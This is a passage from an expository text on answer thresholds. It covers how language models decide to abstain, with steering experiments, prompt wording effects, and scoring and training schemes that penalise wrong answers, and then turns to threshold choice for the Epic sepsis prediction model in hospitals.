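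Still, confidence was by far the best predictor of abstention the researchers tested, with an effect about ten times as large as that of difficulty, the Wikipedia measure or any topic measure.

### Changing the confidence from inside

Confidence might predict abstention without causing it. To test this, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. From questions Gemma had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred it. They used the average difference in internal activity between the two groups as the "high confidence" pattern, and its reverse as the "low confidence" pattern.

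They then tried both patterns on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% with the low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the high-confidence steering. Going from the first to the second would have made Gemma seem much more confident to a user without adding to its knowledge, and it raised the share of all questions answered wrongly from about 14% to 43%.

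Steering could have worked by changing the model's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes, attributed 67.1% of steering's effect to confidence and 26.2% to the decision rule.

The 67.1% calls for some scepticism because the supposed cause, a change in confidence, is very close to being the outcome itself. The researchers measured that change as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in option 5's probability. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than the best answer. The steering pattern has a similar problem. The researchers built it by comparing Gemma's preference for answering with its preference for abstaining, so it may reflect willingness to answer as much as confidence.

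A later experiment partly answers this objection. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, built steering patterns for the newer Gemma 4 31B from questions that offered no way to abstain. One pattern came from the model's ratings of its confidence and another from its token probabilities. Each changed how often the model abstained, even after Kumaran removed what the two had in common. The causal claim therefore looks sound, but the exact split between confidence and decision rule still looks doubtful.

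### Telling the model which threshold to use

In the last phase, the researchers stated a threshold, T%, in the prompt and did not change the model's internals. The model had to estimate privately, from 0 to 100, the chance that its answer was right, then answer if the estimate was above T and choose option 5 if it was below. The researchers ran the questions at values of T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

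All four models in the analysis abstained more as T rose, but none followed the instruction exactly. The last column of the table gives the stated threshold at which each model abstains half the time when it is 80% confident. For a model that followed the instruction exactly, that threshold would be 80%.

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Abstained when allowed to | Implicit threshold | Stated threshold at which it abstains half the time |
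|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |

GPT-4o was the furthest off. Its fitted line is

stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in per cent. At a confidence of 60% this gives about 10%, so GPT-4o would withhold half of its 60%-confident answers even when the prompt asked for only 10% confidence. At every level of confidence, the stated threshold on this line is lower than the confidence itself, which means that GPT-4o was always more cautious than its instructions.

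DeepSeek was too ready to answer questions of average difficulty, although the researchers describe it as almost ideal. It looks that way in the last column because those figures were calculated with the difficulty term set to zero, which corresponds to questions that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 runs. With the published coefficients and a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's figure rises to about 96% and Gemma's to 62%, while the other two move by about three points.

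This phase gives the best evidence that confidence and threshold are separate inputs to the decision to answer. The researchers measured confidence in the first phase, before mentioning any threshold, and it still predicted which questions GPT-4o would skip. Adding it to a statistical model that contained only the stated threshold more than doubled the explanatory power, and the two had effects of about equal size. When the researchers measured confidence after stating the threshold, the instruction had already shifted it, partly because any probability that moves to option 5 leaves less for the real answers.

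Each ten-point increase in the threshold T raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 percentage points. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.75, so many right answers had low confidence and many wrong ones had high confidence. A higher threshold therefore discarded many right answers as well as many wrong ones.

### How much depends on the wording

GPT-4o's 77% comes from a prompt that urged caution and falsely suggested that some questions had no answer. The original experiment didn't test GPT-4o without this warning, but the follow-up did, in a slightly different task. Kumaran first had each model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether to give it to the user or abstain. One version of the second prompt contained almost the same warning as before, including "better to be safe than sorry", while the other only asked for a decision.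 GPT-4o abstained on 72.2% of questions with the warning and on 34.6% without it. Since the model was judging the same answers in both versions, the warning accounted for the whole difference of nearly 38 points.

The form of the task also affects how often a model abstains. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 27% of questions when "don't answer" was a fifth option, and on 68% when it had to decide whether to abstain after already giving an answer. The warning was nearly identical, and the questions came from the same source, though the second set was larger. Someone who saw only one of these results could misjudge how willing Gemma is to answer in general.

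Gemma also followed stated thresholds poorly at first. With the prompt that worked for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a stated threshold of 100%, 13 of them got Gemma to abstain more than 80% of the time. The researchers used the one that reached 100% abstention, and Gemma's figure in the last column of the table comes from that prompt. This shows that Gemma can follow a threshold, but if a developer had used the original wording, the threshold would have had almost no effect.

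The researchers also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Abstention under the same cautious prompt therefore ranged from 4% to 82% across models. An implicit threshold is best understood as a property of a particular model with a particular prompt and answer format, so it would be a mistake to quote 77% as a general fact about GPT-4o or language models.

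### Newer models and their stated confidence

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the original experiment didn't let models reason before answering. The follow-up included four models that do: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and a version of Qwen 3. Across four sets of questions of varying difficulty, all four abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. The basic finding therefore extends to reasoning models, at least in tests by the same laboratory. The follow-up didn't estimate a threshold for each model, so the 77% has no newer equivalent. A threshold would be harder to estimate for reasoning models, because the probability they assign to their final answer is often close to 100% whether or not it is right.

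The follow-up also found that, across eight models, a model's own confidence ratings were better at predicting whether it would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was right. The average difference in AUROC was 0.16. For GPT-4o's percentage ratings on the SimpleQA questions, the AUROC was 0.84 for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer and 0.61 for predicting whether the answer was right.

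The ratings seem to partly reflect a readiness to commit to an answer that has little to do with being right. Kumaran tested whether they were instead just noisy estimates of correctness, with the model abstaining whenever the rating fell too low. In that case, the rating would predict abstention better than it predicts correctness simply because the decision depends on it. For the four models without reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that the token probabilities could account for. What was left still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

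In Gemma 4, this readiness was already detectable in the internal activity just after the answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. A simple classifier using that activity predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. This makes it harder to separate an initial estimate of confidence from a threshold applied afterwards. The readiness can't be a final decision, however, because the models generally abstained less when the later prompt left out the warning. Token probabilities fit the separation better, since in models without reasoning they predicted abstention and correctness about equally well on average.

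### Writing the system prompt

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer places before every conversation. Someone who writes "be careful" or "only answer if you are sure" in a system prompt is raising the threshold for answering, probably without thinking of it as a number. A user who then reads "I don't know" can't tell whether the model had little idea of the answer or had a fairly good idea but fell short of a high threshold.

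Stating an explicit number makes the developer's intention clearer but doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Based on the fitted line, a developer who wanted GPT-4o to answer half the time at 80% confidence would have had to ask for a threshold of 46%. No instruction improves the model's underlying estimate of its chance of being right, either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same point about scoring rules that reward abstaining, which encourage a model to abstain when its confidence is low but don't ensure that its confidence is accurate.

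A developer can measure a prompt's effect by asking the model a few hundred questions with known answers, first without a way to abstain and then with the intended prompt, and counting how many wrong and right answers disappear. For GPT-4o, the cautious prompt removed 229 wrong answers and 337 right ones per thousand questions. The developer needs to repeat the test whenever the model changes, because DeepSeek skipped four in five questions when given the same sentence that Llama received, while Llama still answered nearly all of them.

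## Rules for saying "I don't know"

A language model can act as though it had a threshold for answering, even if nobody chose one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* estimated thresholds of this kind. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of this behaviour to how developers score their models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They argue that the scoring encourages guessing, as an exam does when a wrong answer loses no more marks than a blank, and that different scoring would change the behaviour.

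### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of such questions a model that always guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know".

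Developers rely on test scores when they choose data, training methods and finished models, so a model can develop a habit of guessing that nobody intended. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model rates each reply from 1 to 10, but the marking guide suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a passable answer containing false statements.

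Models invent facts before anyone has scored them, so scoring can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the errors of a calibrated base model. Roughly, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate when its probabilities are used to sort true statements from false ones. Facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, are hard to sort. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A finished product could still avoid inventing facts, for example by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could push a model in that direction, and scoring may help explain why so much guessing remains afterward.

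The argument is based on incentives, and the paper includes no experiment that trains the same model under two marking schemes and compares the results. The closest test is the one by Damani and colleagues, described earlier, in which rewarding only correct answers produced stated confidence that couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. That result supports the argument, although the test measured confidence and not abstention.

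### Similar accuracy, different answer policies

OpenAI's post compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions that the GPT-4o experiment also drew on. The last row of the table can be calculated from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |

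The older o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than the newer model's, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model could have matched that accuracy by guessing at the 52% of questions it skipped, as long as about one guess in 25 was right.

The table compares two different models, so it can't show by itself how much of the gap comes from policy and how much from knowledge. Better evidence comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*. Once the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, the newer model became more accurate than o4-mini. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the SimpleQA questions right with no special instructions, and 46% when told always to make its best guess. The model was the same both times, so most of those nine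 points were probably right answers that it normally withheld.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p > L / (1 + L), which is the cost rule for thresholds again, with a forgone right answer costing 1 point and a wrong answer costing L. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the examiner sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

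L = t / (1 − t)

With this penalty, the average score for answering simplifies to (p − t) / (1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The next table gives the penalties for three thresholds, along with ordinary marking, and applies them to the two OpenAI models, in points per hundred questions. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
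|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

The newer model scores higher than the older one once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 of a point. But a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0 and beat them both at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. Neither model was told about these penalties, so the scores only measure how their usual policies would perform.

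Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state how answers will be scored, which they call an open rubric. Their suggested wording begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the points. An equivalent version gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If t is 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

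A model has behavioural calibration if, for every stated threshold t, it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t. It never has to state a percentage. An examiner could check its calibration by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the right and wrong answers at each.

The *Nature* paper tests how the scoring would affect a developer's decisions. Four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each of 4,326 questions twice, judged whether their own two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the same method raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

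A hidden penalty would also have favoured the method. Stating the penalty had a separate benefit, because the models adjusted to it. When each error lost 1 point, GPT-5 without the checking step scored 0.05 if the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 if it did. The adjustment was too small at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero.

Adoption has been patchy. The *Nature* paper mentions a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, implying a threshold of 50%. ConfidenceBench, described earlier, penalises misplaced confidence in a different way. Both are specialist tests, but Kalai and colleagues mainly want to change the benchmarks that already dominate the rankings, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. In their 2026 paper, they found that the vast majority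 of popular benchmarks still mark answers only right or wrong.

### Stating the threshold in a prompt

Smaller models may hardly respond to a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With the threshold t at 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

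With the extra line, abstention was already at 93% when t was 0.5, which left little room for it to rise. But the threshold also failed without the extra line, where raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 points. One model treated up to 40% of the questions inconsistently across thresholds, for example by answering at a strict threshold after abstaining at a looser one.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own chance of being right. To check, Moon put that chance in the prompt, so the model only had to compare it with the threshold. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some of them also gave weight to their own opinion of the answer, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the comparison. Still, someone who saw only the 91% could easily have concluded that these models were following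 a strict rule.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to state its confidence, tell it the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining), and give it five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, so the payoffs imply a threshold of 70%.

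Whenever the model abstained, the researchers had it give its best guess anyway, so they could count how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. They used questions from PopQA, many of which are about obscure people and things. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

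Errors fell, but on average 64% of the answers the model gave were right, whereas a model that followed the scoring with accurate confidence would answer only when it was more than 70% confident. The model followed even more extreme scoring only loosely. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 implies a threshold above 99%, yet the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42% in that comparison. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer still earned 1, answering was never worthwhile, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right.

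The effect of a vaguer instruction was even harder to control. When the prompt simply told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. The researchers also ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and kept the top ones, matching the number kept under I-CALM. This simpler method did slightly better for GPT-5 mini, with 32% of answers wrong. I-CALM did better for Llama (52% wrong against 57%), and the two were about level for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

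### Training a model to obey a threshold

If prompts have only a loose effect, a developer can try training the model to follow the threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance did this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on maths problems. For each problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt using Kalai and colleagues' wording, and penalised errors by t / (1 − t).

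The training didn't work. The model abstained about as often whatever the threshold t was, and too often even at t = 0, where guessing carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), also partly from ByteDance Seed, identifies a more specific cause. The training method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Most groups contain at most two different rewards, such as one for right answers and one for wrong. Dividing then cancels out the size of the gap between them. A 9-point penalty for a wrong answer therefore has the same effect on training as a 1-point penalty, so the model can't learn from the penalty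 what t means.

He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, penalties grow without limit as t approaches 1 (at t = 0.99 the penalty is 99 points), and a few cases with high t can outweigh the rest. So they multiplied all the rewards at a given t by (1 − t)^b, and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best decision, so answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above t.

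The resulting version of Qwen3-4B did respond to the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the questions answered from about 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%. Learning to follow a threshold helps little on questions where the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On a version of SimpleQA, where the model could answer only 5% of the questions correctly, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for a model with ordinary training.

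Wu and colleagues had more success when they took the threshold out of the prompt. They trained the model to state a confidence q with each answer, and withheld the answer afterwards if q was below t. To choose the reward, they averaged the thresholded payoff over all values of t from 0 to 1, after rescaling it to run from −1 to 1. The average comes to

2qy − q² = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used, so a reward for accurate confidence is also a reward for good decisions averaged over every threshold a user might choose.

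On 100 very hard maths problems, with a cut-off of 50%, the model either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the same model after ordinary training. The benefit carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues compare this favourably with some leading models of the time, but GPT-5's error was 0.10.

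An outside threshold like this one guarantees that a higher t never produces more answers, but it doesn't guarantee good answers. Moon also applied thresholds outside the model, after using questions with known answers to correct the model's confidence. When Moon made the correction on one trivia collection and tested it on PopQA, a threshold of 75% did worse than never answering. A deployer who corrects confidence on easy questions will set the threshold too low for hard ones.

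### What developers' written rules leave open

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to the *Nature* paper, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI's post paraphrases the document as saying that it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, had a finer ranking, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is.

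None of these rules specifies a threshold. If a right answer scores 1 point and no answer scores 0, OpenAI's ranking requires only that a wrong answer score below 0. A penalty of L points for a wrong answer gives a threshold of t = L / (1 + L), so the ranking is compatible with thresholds as low as 1% and as high as 99%. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague for this reason.

Hedging adds a second threshold. Suppose a confident answer scores 1 if right and −3 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 0.5 if right and −0.5 if wrong, and silence scores 0. Hedging then scores better on average than silence when the chance of being right is above 50%, and a confident answer scores better than a hedged one above about 83%. Different scores in the same order would change both thresholds, so two companies could adopt the same five-step ranking and build chatbots that sound very different.

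General principles can still shift a threshold. The prompt in the *I-CALM* experiments included five principles, none of which mentions a probability. Removing them raised the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 68%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 36% to 42%. Principles that a developer uses in training may work differently, but the result suggests that someone who writes a sentence about humility may also be deciding how often a model answers.

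### Abstention and policy refusal

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for the largest safe dose of a medicine for a small child, and the chatbot replies, "I can't help with that. Please ask a pharmacist." This may be an abstention, meaning that the model's best figure had only a 60% chance of being right, which was below its threshold for answering. Or it may be a policy refusal, meaning that the deployer banned dosing advice and the model would have given the same reply even if its figure had been almost certain to be right.

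Pasting the medicine's official leaflet into the conversation should raise the model's confidence and turn an abstention into an answer, but it shouldn't affect a ban. Lowering the threshold would also end an abstention but not a refusal. Zong and colleagues draw the same line between withholding a poorly supported answer and refusing on safety grounds. They illustrate the norms behind it with a question about a legal deadline. A friend who has only watched courtroom dramas ought to say "I don't know". A corporate lawyer may be breaking professional rules by answering at all if the case is outside their field and in a place where they aren't licensed.

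A user often sees only the reply, which may be worded the same way whether the system withheld an answer because of a rule or because of its confidence estimate. Even researchers with the full set of replies have trouble identifying abstentions. In one part of Moon's study, about 8% of replies withheld an answer without saying so in the first sentence, compared with 13% that did say so. For one model, the abstention rate was 20% by one method of counting and 1% by another. The causes can also overlap. If a deployer allows dosing advice only when the model is at least 99% confident, for example, an abstention results from both the deployer's rule and the model's estimate.

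Confusing a policy refusal with an abstention can do harm. A parent who takes a policy refusal for ignorance may conclude that the answer is obscure and go to a less careful chatbot. A parent who takes an abstention for a policy refusal may rephrase the question to get round the supposed ban, and get the guess that the threshold had blocked. Even a small change to the prompt can have this effect. Moon trained one model to abstain according to a stated threshold, and at a threshold of 75% it answered 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%. A developer could reduce the confusion by having the system give its reason, for example "I'm not sure of the figure" or "I'm not allowed to give doses here". This would help only if the stated reason came from whatever stopped the answer, since a model can produce either sentence even when it is false.

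### Who should choose the threshold

No single threshold t suits everyone. The *Nature* paper contrasts an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented figure for how much weight a lift can carry. A threshold strict enough for the lift would make the chatbot say "I don't know" about acronyms too often to be useful. Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the likely harm, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the problem, the use and the user.

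Their reply is to state t openly and let it vary. If t is hidden, a model that answers more often will score best under a small penalty and one that abstains more often will score best under a large penalty, so developers will argue about which penalty is fair. If each question includes its own t, the test is fair even when the value is arbitrary, and one model can score best at every value. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's authors, likewise describes a target that "could change depending on the context".

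This works well for tests but less well in everyday use. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold in real prompts. An on-screen control would make it easier to set one, but most people would probably leave it at the default, which somebody still has to choose. A mistake may also harm people other than the user. For example, a building manager who accepts an answer about the lift that has a 70% chance of being right is accepting that risk for the passengers as well.

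A control's label also has to be accurate. On He and colleagues' results, answers given at a setting marked "90%" would have been right about 81% of the time across their benchmarks, and far less often on obscure facts. A hospital pharmacy or a bank's help desk could check this by collecting several hundred questions of the kind its users ask and measuring how often the answers are right at each setting. It could then print that figure beside the control. The developer of a general chatbot can't do the same for every subject its users might bring up, but it could publish the default threshold and the error rates it found on named sets of questions. Users could then at least see how much caution the developer had chosen for them.

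## Medicine: the Epic sepsis alarm

A hospital chooses the score at which its sepsis alarm sounds. In many US hospitals, that alarm is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the electronic record software sold by Epic Systems. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call the model perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. They also cite research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis raised mortality by 4%, so missing a case can do great harm.

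### From score to alert

Every 15 minutes, the model uses data from a patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, to produce a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches the hospital's threshold, staff receive an alert. At two Houston hospitals, the alert is a message that interrupts doctors and nurses when they open the patient's chart.

Epic recommends thresholds, but each hospital makes the final choice. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company told hospitals to "balance false negatives against false positives for each type of user". It suggested a low threshold for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. The same patient could therefore trigger an alert for one team and not for another.

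The model has two versions. Version 1, from 2018, adds up factors using fixed weights. Version 2, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

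Both versions score patients from 0 to 100, but the scores mean different things, and a nurse who sees a score of 30 can't tell from the number alone which meaning applies. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the university, described the version 1 score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a higher version 2 score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability.

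### The 2021 Michigan study

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent test of version 1, using 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital system. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank septic patients above others, was 0.63. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

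At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and about 6,100 patients without sepsis. Its PPV, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all hospitalisations, so a flagged patient was less than twice as likely to have it as the average patient.

False alarms on this scale can cause alert fatigue, in which staff who see many needless warnings start to ignore all of them. The number of alerts also depends on which patients are in the hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts rose sharply across 24 US hospitals, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because operations had been cancelled.

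Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration" and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics and might otherwise have been missed, or one for every 38 patients flagged. A hospital might reasonably accept this ratio if checking a patient takes a few minutes, but might not if each alert leads to blood tests and antibiotics.

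The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. Singh said that Michigan used it for its inpatients and that many other institutions used 5 or 6. If the score were a percentage chance of sepsis, then under the cost rule for thresholds, choosing 6 would mean treating a missed case as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

### What another threshold could have fixed

A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, as Epic said. But the model already missed two-thirds of septic patients at a threshold of 6, and raising the threshold could only have increased that share.

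A rough calculation shows how little a change of threshold can achieve when the AUROC is 0.63. Suppose the scores of septic and non-septic patients, suitably rescaled, follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give that AUROC. At the false-alarm rate found in Michigan, these curves predict a sensitivity of 31%, close to the 33% observed. The other rows of the table use the same curves to estimate the results at other thresholds.

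| Threshold | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, to halve the alerts | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| 6, as observed | 18% | 33% | 12% |
| Lower, to catch 60% of cases | 43% | 60% | 9% |
| Lower still, to catch 80% | 66% | 80% | 8% |

Halving the number of alerts would barely have made each one more likely to be correct, and catching most cases would have meant flagging nearly half the hospital's patients. The real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the top of the range, so a very high threshold might do better than this estimate suggests. Aquino cites an Epic report in which the PPV was 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. A hospital that wanted only a few credible alerts might have accepted the higher threshold, but it would have needed another way to find most of its septic patients.

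The tuning argument has a similar limit. A hospital using version 1 could move the threshold or restrict the alarm to wards where it worked better, but it couldn't retrain the model, which is possible with version 2.

The model also had a timing problem that no threshold could solve. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so part of its score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss in a later test using only data from before patients had received medical tests or treatment. Dutta and colleagues give its AUROC in that test as 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

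*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 in two Houston emergency departments, which used Epic's recommended threshold of 6. The model raised an alert in 5% of the 145,885 visits studied from 2023, compared with 18% in Michigan at the same threshold. For sepsis within six hours of the alert, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the PPV was 7.6%.

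Counting sepsis at any point in the visit raised the PPV to 31.4%, but that figure includes late alerts. Half of the 2,253 alerts for patients with sepsis appeared after the sepsis had begun. One weakness of the study is that staff could see the alerts and may have ordered tests because of them. The study still weakens Epic's defence considerably, because it examined a real deployment at the setting Epic recommended.

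In 2023 Epic made the opposite complaint about another study, which had found that Epic's alerts came late. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most Epic customers use, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. Both complaints can be fair, because any single threshold involves a trade-off. Reporting results across the range of thresholds, as the newer studies do, makes such disputes easier to settle.

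### Version 2 in four health systems

In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published the largest test of version 2, covering 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. Each had retrained the model on its own past patients before switching it on. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

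To compare the four hospitals, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60% of septic patients. This score was a benchmark for the study, not necessarily the threshold that any of the hospitals used. The row for encounters flagged is calculated from the other published figures.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
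| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters flagged at that score | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Catching 60% of septic patients takes a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would catch fewer if it used Emory's threshold, while Emory would catch more with Michigan's but have more false alarms. A vendor therefore can't get the same catch rate at every hospital by recommending one threshold.

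The PPV also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than OHSU, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. If MetroHealth had had OHSU's share of septic patients, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, its alarm would have been right about half the time.

The large differences in scores may reflect both retraining, which gave each health system a somewhat different model, and differences between their patients. Michigan and OHSU contributed data from large specialist centres, where patients tended to stay longer and more of the sepsis began after they had left the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think such cases are harder to predict. The study didn't test the model without retraining, so it can't show how much of the difference retraining caused.

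Michigan's 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded those scores. This excluded patients who became septic within that hour without a blood count, or 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%.

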